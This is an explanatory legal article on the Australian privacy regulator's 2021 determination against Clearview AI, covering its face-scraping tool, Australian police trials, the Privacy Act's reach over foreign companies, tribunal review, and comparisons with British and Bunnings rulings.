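# The Australian privacy regulator's 2021 determination against Clearview AI

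## What did Clearview AI do, and how did the case begin?

On 14 October 2021 Angelene Falk, then the Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner, found that the US company Clearview AI had breached Australia's Privacy Act 1988. The company had copied photographs of faces from the web and turned them into biometric templates, numerical representations of a face that software can compare with others. Falk ordered it to stop collecting images and templates from individuals in Australia and to destroy those it held. Her agency, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published the determination, cited as [2021] AICmr 54, on 3 November 2021.

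### How the tool works

Clearview AI is a Delaware company that sells mostly to police. In a sales sheet, it described its product as a facial recognition system made for law enforcement and intelligence work, already used by hundreds of US agencies. An officer with a photograph of an unknown person can use it to find other photographs of that person on the web, and the pages where those photographs appear may include the person's name.

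Bloch, Hall and Brown, in *A tale of two OAIC investigations*, describe the process that the Commissioner examined:

1. A web crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, copies images of faces from public pages, along with each image's web address and metadata (the descriptive data attached to an image file). The usual name for this automated copying is scraping.
2. Software turns each face into a template, which the determination also calls a vector.
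3. A registered user uploads a photograph, the "probe image", and the software makes a template of that face too.
4. The tool compares the new template with all the stored ones.
5. The user sees the matching images, with links to the pages they came from.

According to the sales sheet, the results appear in order of similarity. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, says that Clearview keeps the images on servers outside Australia and the templates in a separate database.

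According to Moritz College of Law (2023), the crawler drew on employment, news and educational sites as well as Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Instagram and the payment app Venmo. Clearview's sales sheet also mentions mugshot websites. People could end up in the database without posting a photograph themselves, since friends and relatives upload pictures of them. Because step 4 compares the probe with every stored template, each search covers everyone in the database, whether or not the police have any interest in them. When she announced her findings, Falk said that only a fraction of the people whose images Clearview had scraped would ever have a connection with a police investigation (OAIC, 2021). She was also concerned about the permanence of facial data, which cannot be cancelled and reissued like a stolen bank card.

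At the time of the determination, Clearview's database held more than three billion images. Larger figures date from later years, such as the figure of over 40 billion that Moritz College of Law gave in December 2023. Clearview's patent application, which Falk cited, covered uses beyond police work, including dating, retail, paying social benefits and controlling access to buildings or devices.

### The police trials

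Between October 2019 and March 2020, Clearview offered free trials to Australian police. iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds* reports that the Australian Federal Police (AFP) and the state police of Victoria, Queensland and South Australia used them. Sadler's *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians* reports that officers searched with pictures of themselves, suspects and victims, some of them children. Some officers found their own faces among the results, according to OODA Loop, so the database held images of people in Australia.

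The AFP trial is the best documented. It ran from 2 November 2019 to 22 January 2020 in the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation, a unit that the AFP leads. The AFP told a parliamentary inquiry that seven officers had taken part, Information Age reported, but the Commissioner later counted ten members of the unit who had registered for accounts. The ten had heard of the tool from other authorities. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI* reports that members uploaded publicly available images, images derived from material on underground marketplaces, and pictures of members of the unit. Documents released to the ABC, the national broadcaster, showed searches for five people of interest, Gizmodo Australia reported. In Victoria, at least five officers signed up from late 2019, according to iTnews' *Victoria Police admits officers trialled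 Clearview AI facial recognition tool*.

None of this was public until the *New York Times* wrote about Clearview on 18 January 2020. Swinburne University's *Australian police are using the Clearview AI facial recognition system* (2020) recounts that Australian forces denied using the tool until someone stole and circulated Clearview's customer list, which included users from all four forces. Victoria Police admitted its trial only after an IT consultant, Justin Warren, obtained documents under freedom of information law. The AFP had refused three such requests on 13 February 2020, saying it had identified no relevant information, and acknowledged the trial in April. This was at least partly due to ignorance. The OAIC found that nobody outside the unit's operational command knew about the trial, and the AFP's media staff issued their first denial without knowing about it.

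According to The New Daily (2020), no Australian force became a paying customer, and the AFP never signed a formal contract. Clearview told the OAIC that it had closed every Australian trial account by the end of March 2020 and was refusing all requests for accounts from Australia. The OAIC found no evidence of new Australian users after that date. But Falk wrote in the determination, as quoted by Sadler, that Clearview had given her no evidence of steps to end its large-scale collection of Australians' biometric information, or to stop showing their images to its remaining users.

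Falk dealt with the AFP's conduct in a separate determination, which the OAIC (2021) announced on 16 December 2021. A privacy code requires Australian government agencies to carry out a privacy impact assessment, a study of a project's risks to people's privacy, before any high-risk project. Extracts in barnoldlaw's *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021), a post on a legal blog, show that none of the ten registered members carried out an assessment or checked whether they needed one. Falk therefore found a breach of clause 12 of the code. She also found a breach of Australian Privacy Principle (APP) 1.2, the rule in the Privacy Act that requires reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems for complying with the law. The AFP had kept no logs of access to the tool, its training module did not teach staff how to recognise a high-risk project, and at least three participants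 had received no privacy training in the preceding year. The AFP argued that the members had weighed the risks in other ways and had judged the need to identify offenders and protect children to be greater. Falk did not accept this as a substitute for an assessment. She directed the AFP to engage an independent assessor and to put the relevant staff through updated training. She accepted that facial recognition might benefit the public if it had proper safeguards, but objected that the AFP had used it without them.

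### From first inquiries to a determination

The OAIC began asking Clearview questions in January 2020, the month of the *New York Times* report, and opened a formal investigation in March, according to Sadler. On 9 July the OAIC (2020) announced that it would continue the investigation jointly with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. The two agencies relied on their memorandum of understanding and on a cross-border enforcement arrangement of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators.

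The regulators cooperated only in gathering evidence. Each applied its own country's statute, reached its own decision and looked separately at its own police, as the OAIC (2021) explained when the joint work ended. When Falk published her findings in November 2021, the ICO was still considering what to do. In May 2022 it issued an enforcement notice and a penalty of £7.5 million. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, overturned both in October 2023 because it considered that European and UK data protection law did not apply to the processing in question. *Clearview AI succeeds in jurisdictional appeal before the First-tier Tribunal* (2023), a post by one of Clearview's barristers, records that result. Digital Policy Alert lists a further appeal from November 2023. The British tribunals' decisions do not affect the validity of the Australian determination,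 which rests on a different Act.

Canada had moved faster than either country. Its federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly investigated the same tool and published their findings on 2 February 2021, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). By then Clearview had left the Canadian market.

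### The law the Commissioner applied

The Privacy Act covers most Australian Government agencies and most organisations with an annual turnover above AU$3 million, as well as organisations that trade in personal information. The Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), set out in Schedule 1 of the Act, govern how an organisation collects, uses and looks after personal information, and what it must tell people. An organisation that has to follow them is called an "APP entity".

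Personal information means information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual, even if no name is attached. Sensitive information is a subset that receives stronger protection, and it includes biometric templates and any biometric information used for automated identification. The difference mattered for Clearview because APP 3.3 generally requires consent before an organisation collects sensitive information, while the Act sets no such general condition for other personal information.

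Clearview argued that it held no personal information because a template could only distinguish one image from another, not identify anyone. Bloch and colleagues explain that Falk rejected this because a template represents one particular person's features and is meant to pick that person's face out from all the others in the database. The person is therefore reasonably identifiable, even if naming them takes further information. The photographs were also personal information, and they became sensitive information because Clearview used them in a biometric identification system.

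The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, published a commentary that welcomed the outcome but questioned whether the reasoning would apply to other uses of facial recognition, or survive an appeal to the courts. The doubt is fair for systems that only count faces or estimate ages, but it has less force against Clearview, whose whole product was matching a face to other pictures of the same person.

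A determination is the formal decision with which the Commissioner can close an investigation. It contains findings on whether the respondent interfered with people's privacy, and it can contain declarations of what the respondent must do or stop doing. Falk made this one under section 52(1A) of the Act (OAIC, 2024), after an investigation she had begun on her own initiative. Section 52(1A)(b), for example, allows the Commissioner to require specified steps within a specified period to prevent the conduct from happening again. She could not impose a fine this way; the OAIC would have had to apply to a court for one.

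Clearview mainly argued that the Privacy Act did not apply to it at all because it was a US company. According to Bloch and colleagues, it therefore offered no specific defence to some of the alleged breaches.

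## Why did Australian law apply to a US company?

Clearview had no office in Australia and earned no revenue there. Courts presume that an Australian statute does not apply to people outside the country unless Parliament has made clear that it should. Section 5B of the Privacy Act extends the Act to foreign companies, but only those with an "Australian link".

### The test in 2021

In 2021 a foreign company had to meet two requirements to have an Australian link. It had to carry on business in Australia, a phrase the Act does not define, and it had to have collected or held the personal information in Australia at or before the time of the conduct.

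The collection requirement was stricter than its wording suggests. In *Facebook Inc v Australian Information Commissioner* (2022), Justice Perram of the Federal Court of Australia explained that the information collected or held in Australia had to be the same information the company had allegedly mishandled. If a company collected data from users in Australia and separately misused data from users in the United States, the Act would not cover the American data.

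### Clearview's case

Clearview argued that it met neither requirement. According to Bloch and colleagues, the company said that it ran its business and stored its images in the United States, had no dealings with individuals in Australia, and had authorised nobody there to use its product. It said its crawler collected images regardless of geography and did not check whether they carried location data. It also argued that any image from Australia on the open web was also published in the United States, where Clearview collected it. iTnews quotes the company telling the Commissioner that downloading an image in the United States "cannot be considered as carrying on business in Australia".

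Some older case law supported Clearview. In *Gebo Investments*, a 2005 decision of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, Justice Barrett compared a foreign website that Australians can read to letters posted from abroad. In his view, neither amounted to carrying on business in Australia without "some physical activity in Australia through human instrumentalities". A program running in New York would not meet that standard. A broader test would also raise a practical problem, because a company that copies the open web contacts servers in many countries and would have to obey all their privacy laws if every contact counted as business. Clearview was not arguing against settled authority, since courts had seldom considered how far the Privacy Act extends abroad, as Lander & Rogers notes.

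### The Commissioner's two grounds

Falk's first ground was the police trials. Clearview had supplied its service to Australian agencies and sent trial users marketing material that encouraged them to run unlimited searches and sign up for paid accounts. She considered it "immaterial" that no agency had paid, because the trials were meant to sell accounts. Such trials are a conventional business activity, but they had ended by March 2020, so on their own they could hardly support a finding about scraping that was still going on in October 2021.

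Falk's second ground was that Clearview carried on business by automatically and repeatedly collecting Australians' facial images and templates over the internet for profit. She distinguished this from merely advertising to Australians on a website. The images were an integral part of what Clearview sold, and the company used its scraping to set itself apart from competitors. She also mentioned that people using Australian internet addresses could still reach Clearview's website, but this adds little because the same is true of most websites.

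Falk inferred from the size of Clearview's database that it included people in Australia. Clearview had gathered billions of images without determining where the people in them were, so some of those people must have been in Australia. It had also let Australians search for themselves and opt out during the trial period, which would have been pointless if it held no pictures of them. The inference is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish where Clearview collected the images, the subject of the collection requirement.

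Falk filled that gap with the Explanatory Memorandum, the government's official commentary on the legislation. According to the memorandum, collection "in Australia" includes collection by an overseas entity from an individual who is physically in the country. Bloch and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Allens, doubted that this passage covered Clearview's conduct. The memorandum's example is a company that collects information from a person through a website, which suggests that the person actively provides the information and has a clearer relationship with the company than the people in Clearview's database had with Clearview. The doubt seems well founded, because Clearview took pictures from other companies' websites and many of the people in them had never heard of it.

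A few months later the Full Court of the Federal Court criticised the same passage for a different reason. The passage rested on the assumption that a company which collects information from people in Australia thereby carries on business there. Justice Perram held that the Act could not be read this way, because the business requirement would then be redundant. The Commissioner therefore had to prove separately that the company carried on business in Australia.

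### The Facebook decision

The Full Court gave that judgment on 7 February 2022, while Clearview's application for review was pending. The Commissioner had sued Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which the developers of the app *This Is Your Digital Life* let political campaigns use personal information from Facebook. About 53 users in Australia had installed the app, but the developers also obtained information on about 311,000 of their Facebook friends. Facebook Inc, the US parent company, asked the court to set aside the service of the Commissioner's claim. It said it had no premises, employees, customers or revenue in Australia, and that Australian users dealt only with its Irish subsidiary.

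At that stage the Commissioner needed only a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer, and the Federal Court of Australia found one. Facebook Inc installed cookies, which are small pieces of stored data, on devices in Australia and managed a tool that let Australian developers offer a Facebook login in their apps. To decide whether such acts amount to carrying on business, a court identifies the transactions that make up or support the business, then asks whether those transactions, or acts ancillary to them, take place in Australia. The test came from a 2017 case about the games company Valve, in which the court declined to treat Justice Barrett's "human instrumentalities" as a fixed rule.

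Justice Perram reasoned that repeated acts in Australia can amount to carrying on business there, even if they earn nothing there and have no commercial character, provided they form part of a business run elsewhere. He drew on older cases about businesses that crossed a boundary. In one, a milkman left two bottles on a verandah outside his licensed zone. This single transaction counted as carrying on business in the new zone because it was part of the business he already ran next door. Justice Perram denied that the law would now cover every company with a website accessible in Australia, since the answer depends on the nature of the business and what it does in the country.

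The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 305* (2022) called the ruling an important step forward for regulators. Facebook challenged the ruling in the High Court, Australia's highest court, arguing that the two activities were non-commercial and that computers in the United States and Sweden performed them. The Australian Information Commissioner replied that acts in Australia ancillary to the business were enough.

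### The Tribunal's narrower route

Clearview had taken the determination to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the merits of government decisions. On 8 May 2023 Senior Member Damien O'Donovan agreed with Falk that the Act applied, but for narrower reasons. According to Smith, Bloch and colleagues in *Ever-expanding jurisdiction*, his test was that a company with no facilities in Australia carries on business there if it repeatedly performs acts in the country that are, or assist, the transactions on which its business is built. The acts need not be commercial in themselves or performed by a human.

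This is close to the test the Full Court applied in the Facebook case. The Tribunal also described Clearview's business in the same terms Chief Justice Allsop had used for Facebook's. It found that Clearview was in the business of extracting value from information about people, according to *The decision is clear* (Kneller, Lynch and Pace, 2023).

Bright Law's *When is a foreign company subject to Australian privacy law?* quotes at length from O'Donovan's application of the test. He divided Clearview's business into three elements: collecting images, developing software to search them, and finding law enforcement clients who would pay licence fees. Without the collecting, there would be nothing to search or sell. Each time Clearview's crawler obtained an image from a server in Australia, the company therefore carried out a transaction that made up or supported its business, even though almost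 everything else happened in the United States. The Australian images did not have to be essential in themselves, because the harvesting as a whole was essential. On this basis, Clearview had had an Australian link since at least February 2020.

The same fact satisfied the collection requirement, because Clearview collected the information in Australia when a server there sent an image to its crawler. O'Donovan did not need Falk's broad reading of the Explanatory Memorandum to reach this result, so the Allens lawyers' doubt about that reading did not affect it.

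O'Donovan's reasoning goes further than the Facebook decision. Facebook Inc had placed data on people's devices in Australia, whereas Clearview installed nothing there. Its crawler sent requests and the servers responded. Justice Perram had thought that installing code on a computer in Australia was obviously different from sending data to it on request from a foreign website. Clearview's situation was the reverse of the second case, because the computer in Australia supplied the data. O'Donovan relied on the repetition of the requests and the importance of the images to Clearview's business. A court might have found that insufficient, but Clearview withdrew its application before the case reached one.

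Three hypothetical photographs show where his line falls:

- **A picture on a server in Sydney.** It counts, because the server sends it to the crawler from Australia. The nationality and whereabouts of the person in it make no difference to the business test.
- **A picture that a woman in Melbourne posts to a global social network, which stores it abroad.** It does not count. When the crawler copies the picture, one foreign server is sending a file to another. The woman's upload was an earlier transaction, and nothing in the later one reveals a connection with Australia.
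- **A picture on a website with a .au address and a server abroad.** This does not count either, since the domain name does not change where the exchange takes place. Clearview's lawyer pointed out in 2023 that the OAIC's own website was hosted outside Australia, according to an investigation by the news site Crikey.

The result would be different if a person in Australia sent the information directly to the foreign business.

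Falk had considered where people were, while the Tribunal considered where servers were. For the woman in Melbourne, the Tribunal's test is close to arbitrary. Large platforms keep identical copies of a picture in several countries, as Crikey explains, so the result can depend on which copy the crawler reaches. But the test is easier for a company to follow, because it can at least estimate a server's location from its internet address. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said in 2024 that the company could not tell who was Australian without citizenship data. Falk's order actually concerned individuals in Australia, whatever their citizenship, but photographs seldom reveal whether someone is in Australia either.

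O'Donovan wrote that Clearview was carrying on business in Australia "so long as" it continued to acquire information from servers there, according to the Shepparton News. Clearview might therefore end the link to Australia by blocking those servers, and still collect most Australians' pictures from copies abroad. Blocking would not excuse earlier breaches. Clearview told the government's lawyers in 2023 that it had been blocking the servers since January of that year.

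### The 2022 amendment and the proposal to narrow it

Before the Tribunal ruled, Parliament amended the Act to remove the collection requirement, with effect from 13 December 2022. A foreign company now has an Australian link if it carries on business in Australia. Falk had welcomed the idea in 2021, when she said that challenges to the Act's reach recurred in her recent cases. According to Smith and colleagues, the change was meant to cover companies that do business in Australia but receive their data from another company in the same group overseas. Such a company could previously say that it had collected nothing in Australia itself.

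But the deleted words had also limited the Act to information with an Australian connection, as Justice Perram's example of the American data shows. The Tribunal observed that, without them, the Act regulates all personal information a linked company handles anywhere in the world. On this reading, a US retailer with a business in Australia would have to follow the APPs for its customers in Brazil. Smith and colleagues say this effect is generally acknowledged to be unintended, and that it goes far beyond the equivalent European, Californian and Chinese laws. Kneller and colleagues also thought the amendment might have gone too far.

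Under the server test and the amendment, the picture of the woman in Melbourne could not give Clearview an Australian link, but once pictures from servers in Australia had created one, the Act would cover hers too. Crikey reports that lawyers for the OAIC made this argument in June 2023, saying that all images likely to show Australians or people in Australia now fell under the Act, whatever server they came from. That would have restored most of what Falk's reasoning had covered.

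The argument requires a link to Australia that existed after 13 December 2022, which is uncertain. Clearview said in mid-2023 that it had paused image collection worldwide in October 2022 and had not resumed. If so, its crawler took nothing from servers in Australia between the start of the amendment and the block in January. A company may still be carrying on business during a temporary pause, however. The OAIC's lawyers also complained that Clearview had offered no proof of its blocking. Clearview had not told the Tribunal about the pause before the May ruling, and the Tribunal never decided its legal effect.

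The Attorney-General's Department published its *Privacy Act Review Report* on 16 February 2023. Proposal 23.1 was to consult on narrowing the Act by adding a requirement to section 5B(3) that the personal information be connected with Australia. The retailer would then not have to apply Australian rules to its Brazilian customers. The Act could still cover the picture from Melbourne if the company had a link to Australia through other conduct. In a brief written after August 2025, the OAIC still described a second tranche of Privacy Act reforms as yet to come.

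### The British comparison

British law uses a different test for foreign companies, and in October 2025 that test led to a result closer to Falk's approach than to the Tribunal's. The United Kingdom has its own version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR can apply to a company abroad when its data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people within the territory, even if the company does not carry on business or use servers there.

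The ICO lost its case in the First-tier Tribunal in October 2023, and three judges of the Upper Tribunal heard the appeal. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), they interpreted "behavioural monitoring" broadly. It can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later use in profiling someone, even if another organisation does the profiling and no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by somebody else, such as a client that searches the company's database. A picture of a person in Manchester could therefore be covered even if Clearview copied it from a server in California.

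Clearview also relied on an exclusion for activities outside the scope of EU law. It argued that its processing was closely connected to the work of foreign police and security agencies, and that regulating it would violate the respect that states owe one another. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the exclusion applied. The Upper Tribunal set that decision aside, holding that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control. It ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide Clearview's appeal against the notice and the penalty.

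## Which privacy principles did Clearview breach, and did the findings survive review?

Falk found that Clearview had breached five of the Australian Privacy Principles. In 2023 the Tribunal agreed with her on two: Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent (APP 3.3) and had no adequate system for complying with the Act (APP 1.2). All five findings depended on Clearview handling personal information, which it denied doing.

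### Faces as personal and sensitive information

Besides claiming that templates could only tell images apart, Clearview argued that the photographs it scraped did not identify the people in them. It conceded that the web addresses shown with search results could help identify someone, but said they did not always do so. *Op-ed* (Richardson, Goldenfein and Andrejevic, 2022) describes this argument and the Commissioner's answer that the people in the photographs were reasonably identifiable because biometric identification was the basic service Clearview sold.

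Falk had decided a harder case two weeks earlier. The convenience-store chain 7-Eleven had put tablets in 700 Australian stores for a customer survey. Each tablet photographed customers at the start and end of the survey. Software turned the photos into templates, which 7-Eleven called faceprints, and compared each one with the others from that tablet in the previous 20 hours. The company wanted to detect people who answered repeatedly, such as employees posing as customers to praise their own work. It did not match the faces with customer records and argued that it was not identifying anyone.

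Falk (2021) rejected that argument in *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd (Privacy)*. In her view, a person is generally identified once someone, or a machine, can distinguish them from every other member of a group. The faceprints were therefore personal information.

Richardson and colleagues consider this reasoning, known as "singling out", less secure than the finding against Clearview. Software may recognise that the same face has appeared twice without anyone being able to connect it to an actual person. Richardson and colleagues doubt that the courts would accept singling out alone, because the Federal Court interpreted personal information narrowly in a 2017 case about the telecommunications company Telstra. The finding against Clearview did not have to rest on singling out, because Clearview's results linked each face to a web page that might name the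 person.

Templates are always sensitive information, but a photograph is sensitive only if it is intended for use in automated identification. Clearview's copy of a holiday picture is therefore sensitive, even though the original on a family blog is ordinary personal information. The Tribunal took the same view of photographs, according to Lander & Rogers' *Case study*.

Bright Law lists five sets of data in Falk's findings:

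- the scraped images
- the templates made from them
- the probe images that police uploaded
- the templates made from the probe images
- the templates of people who had asked to opt out

Clearview generated the templates itself, but this still counted as collecting them. Falk explained in the 7-Eleven case that an organisation also "collects" information by creating it from other information it holds.

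### Consent

Under APP 3.3, an organisation may collect sensitive information only if the person consents and the information is reasonably necessary for the organisation's functions or activities, unless one of the few exceptions in APP 3.4 applies. For consent to be valid, the person must have adequate information, agree voluntarily and be able to understand and communicate the decision. The consent must also be current and specific. An organisation can sometimes infer consent from what a person does, but not if their intention is ambiguous.

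Clearview had not asked the people in its database for permission, so it could rely only on implied consent. According to *Clearview AI slammed for breaching Australians' privacy on numerous fronts* (2021), Falk's view was that posting a picture on social media is not a clear sign that a person agrees to a company they have never heard of collecting it for profit. People who post a picture publicly may well expect strangers to look at it, and even to copy it, but that does not mean they agree to a company making a biometric template from it and selling searches to police.

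She also rejected the argument that people had consented by failing to opt out. According to Bloch and colleagues, she held that individuals should not have to find out for themselves that a company is collecting their information. Social media companies generally discourage scraping, so their users had little reason to expect it. Many people also appear in pictures that someone else uploaded, and Clearview could not infer consent from anything they had done.

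The opt-out process was a further problem because anyone who wanted to leave the database had to supply more biometric information. Clearview's online form asked for a valid email address and a photograph, and the company turned the photograph into another template.

Clearview's privacy policy did not establish consent either, because it gave no clear information about templates and bundled uses together so that people could not accept some and refuse others. Falk acknowledged that the Act permits collection without consent in some cases involving threats to life or public safety, but found that these exceptions did not apply.

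### Unfair means

APP 3.5 requires an organisation to collect personal information by lawful and fair means. Richardson and colleagues give four reasons for Falk's finding that Clearview's means were unfair. First, people did not know about the scraping and could not reasonably have expected it. Second, the information was sensitive. Third, very few of the people in the database would ever have anything to do with the police. Fourth, although police use gave the service some public purpose, Clearview ultimately collected the images for commercial gain.

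In the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy* (2021), Falk also said that the risk of harm extended to vulnerable groups such as children and victims of crime, whose images users could search. She mentioned identity theft and misidentification, and said that indiscriminate scraping could affect the freedom of anyone who felt under surveillance.

Clearview argued publicly that its tool helped to solve crimes. On its website, it said the tool helped agencies "accurately and rapidly identify suspects, persons of interest, and victims" (quoted in Kneller and Pace, 2021, *How to infringe the Privacy rights of millions of Australians*). It also promised police there that they would get good leads for less work. Falk did not accept that these benefits made the intrusion necessary, legitimate and proportionate.

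Clearview's case is stronger here than on consent. An investigator with a picture of an unknown child cannot know in advance whose photographs will be useful, so a tool that covers only known suspects would often fail. The Australian Federal Police had tried Clearview in a unit that handles such cases. But the same argument would justify a database of everyone, and a private company had built this one without any legal limit on whom it included. By October 2021 Australian police no longer had access, so any benefit to people in Australia had to come from searches by foreign agencies.

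Clearview's lawyer, Mark Love, responded that the Commissioner had misunderstood how the company worked and that it had broken no law, according to Biometric Update's *Oosto backs call for scraped biometrics deletion, Clearview fires back*. During the investigation, however, the company had relied on a jurisdictional argument and offered no defence to several of the alleged breaches.

### Notice, accuracy and compliance systems

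APP 5 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to tell people that it is collecting their information, how, and why. It must do so before or at the time of collection or, if that is impracticable, as soon as practicable afterwards. Falk found that Clearview had not taken such steps. Publishing a privacy policy was not enough, because people who had never heard of the company had no reason to look for its policy.

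In the 7-Eleven case, there was a simple and cheap remedy. Falk said the chain should have put a notice on or near the tablet, where customers would see it before the camera took their picture. Clearview couldn't do this because it had no direct contact with the people in its photographs, and to notify them individually it would first have had to identify them. One could treat this as an excuse for giving no notice or as a reason not to collect the images. APP 5.1 leaves some room for the excuse, since it requires only "such steps (if any) as are reasonable in the circumstances".

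APP 10.2 concerns the quality of information that an organisation uses or discloses. Falk found that Clearview had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the information it disclosed was accurate, given the purpose of the disclosure. Facial recognition calculates how similar two faces are, and LSJ, an Australian legal journal, notes that it can match a photograph to the wrong person (a false positive) or miss the right one (a false negative).

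The size of the database makes false positives a particular concern. If a system wrongly matched only one face in a million, a search of three billion images would still return about 3,000 wrong faces. That rate is hypothetical, and ranking the closest matches first would reduce the problem, but the police could still investigate an innocent person. Clearview could have argued that its results were only leads for officers to check, as its website called them leads, but the website also promised accurate identification.

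The fifth breach was of APP 1.2, the rule on compliance systems, which the Australian Federal Police also broke. *Clearview AI slammed for breaching Australians' privacy on numerous fronts* connects this finding with Clearview's opt-out form, which the company introduced at the start of 2020 and later removed. After that, Australians could opt out only by email. Even with a better form, Clearview would still have breached APP 3.3, because it would have collected people's biometric information before they could object.

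### What the Tribunal upheld

Before the Tribunal, Clearview added the argument that it was exempt from the principles as a small business. According to Kneller and colleagues, Senior Member O'Donovan rejected this because Clearview's turnover was above the AU$3 million limit and because it disclosed personal information to law enforcement agencies for a benefit. The second reason would have excluded Clearview from the exemption even if its turnover had been below the limit.

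O'Donovan then considered the alleged breaches afresh. The table compares his findings with Falk's.

| Principle | Commissioner, 2021 | Tribunal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APP 3.3: consent for sensitive information | Breach | Breach, for data from servers in Australia |
| APP 3.5: fair means | Breach | No breach |
| APP 5: notice | Breach | No breach |
| APP 10.2: accuracy | Breach | Not among the issues listed by Lander & Rogers |
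| APP 1.2: compliance systems | Breach | Breach, as a consequence of the APP 3.3 breach |

The Tribunal agreed with Falk's main point on consent but found a narrower breach. Bright Law describes the breach as collecting data that included sensitive information from servers in Australia, without consent, since at least February 2020. This narrower finding follows from O'Donovan's view that Clearview's link with Australia was its requests to those servers. The finding covers the scraping, but does not obviously cover the photographs that police uploaded or the templates of people who opted out.

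The breach of APP 1.2 followed almost automatically, because a company that collects sensitive information on this scale with no way to obtain consent has no system for complying with APP 3.3.

O'Donovan did not consider the scraping unfair, according to Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act* (2023). Lander & Rogers reports that he also found no breach of the notice requirement, but does not give his reasons on either principle. It is unclear whether he thought it fair to copy openly published pictures or disagreed with Falk about the likely harm. His two conclusions on collection are compatible, since a company can fail to obtain consent without using unfair methods. The words "if any" in APP 5.1 may explain his finding on notice.

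The accuracy finding, under APP 10.2, was apparently not in dispute before the Tribunal. Lander & Rogers lists APPs 1.2, 3.3, 3.5 and 5.1 as the principles at issue. It adds that the Tribunal was satisfied Clearview had breached no "other APP". This is weak evidence that O'Donovan disagreed with Falk about accuracy, because a tribunal is unlikely to have cleared the company of a breach that nobody had asked it to consider.

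Falk's five findings all remain formally in place, because Clearview withdrew its application before the Tribunal made a final decision.

### Bunnings and the exceptions to consent

A later case shows that facial recognition without consent can be lawful. Bunnings, an Australian hardware retailer, used it in 62 stores for a period between 2018 and 2021. According to iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed*, the company kept pictures of hundreds of people it wanted to recognise. Its system made a template of each customer who came in and compared it with the templates of those people. In November 2024, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind found that Bunnings had breached the Act.

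On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that heard Clearview's case, partly overturned her determination against Bunnings. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) describes the result as a partial success for the retailer. Bunnings had argued that a picture of a face was not sensitive biometric information. Codea's *Balancing privacy and surveillance in commercial settings* explains that the Tribunal disagreed and referred to O'Donovan's decision, which had used the example of a person unlocking a smartphone. That part of the reasoning against Clearview has therefore held up in a second case.

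Bunnings succeeded under section 16A of the Act, which sets out "permitted general situations" in which an organisation does not need consent, including some that involve serious threats to safety. The Administrative Review Tribunal accepted that Bunnings faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders. It weighed this, along with the size and layout of the stores and the fact that they sold axes, drills and other products that people could use as weapons, against a significant intrusion into customers' privacy. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC*, safeguards such as the almost immediate deletion of biometric information that did not match outweighed the intrusion. Kind, however, had held that the technology's limitations meant Bunnings could not reasonably have believed it was necessary.

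Bunnings still lost on transparency and governance. National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026) reports that its breach of APP 1.2 included failing to carry out a formal, documented risk assessment. The OAIC also welcomed the finding that Bunnings had breached APP 5 by not giving customers proper notice. Bunnings could have notified people at the door, which Clearview could not do.

Clearview would have had much more difficulty relying on the exception. Bunnings was responding to a known danger in its own stores, and it compared customers with a list of hundreds. Clearview collected billions of images before any agency had asked about the people in them, and it kept both the images and the templates indefinitely. It could have cited the serious crimes its clients were investigating, but it would have had to explain why those crimes made it necessary to collect images of people unconnected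 with them. 7-Eleven could not have cited a comparable threat, since it only wanted more reliable survey results.

The Privacy Commissioner said in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that she had not filed an appeal. The regulator has since revised its advice to retailers to reflect the ruling, but says in *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* that there is still "a high bar" for using facial recognition in Australia.

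## What did the order require, and has it been enforced?

Falk ordered Clearview to do three things:

1. stop collecting facial images and biometric templates from individuals in Australia
2. destroy the images and templates it had already collected from them
3. confirm in writing that it had complied.

Clearview had 90 days to comply and was required to confirm that it had done so, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. The 90 days ended on 12 January 2022, counting from the date of the determination. The OAIC has not gone to court to enforce the order, and in August 2024 it announced that it would take no further action for the time being.

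The second duty is hard to carry out. Clearview's crawler collected pictures without regard to geography, so the company had no ready list of Australian faces to delete. It could have looked for clues in metadata and web addresses, but many pictures would have had none. To be thorough, it would have had to delete every picture it could not link to a country, or find out more about the people in those pictures. Pausing the crawler and blocking servers in Australia, as Clearview later said it had done, would not remove pictures already in the database.

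### Why the OAIC would need a court

If Clearview ignores the order, somebody has to ask a court to enforce it, because a determination does not bind a company in the way a judgment does. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Resolution of privacy complaints* explains that only a court can exercise the judicial power of the Commonwealth.

Section 55A of the Privacy Act, reproduced in AustLII's *Privacy Act 1988*, allows the Commissioner to ask a court to enforce a determination. A complainant can too, but only if the determination followed a complaint. Falk started the Clearview investigation on her own initiative, and Global Compliance News' *Administrative Remedies* confirms that only the Commissioner can apply in such cases. A person who finds their face in the database therefore cannot use section 55A to have it removed.

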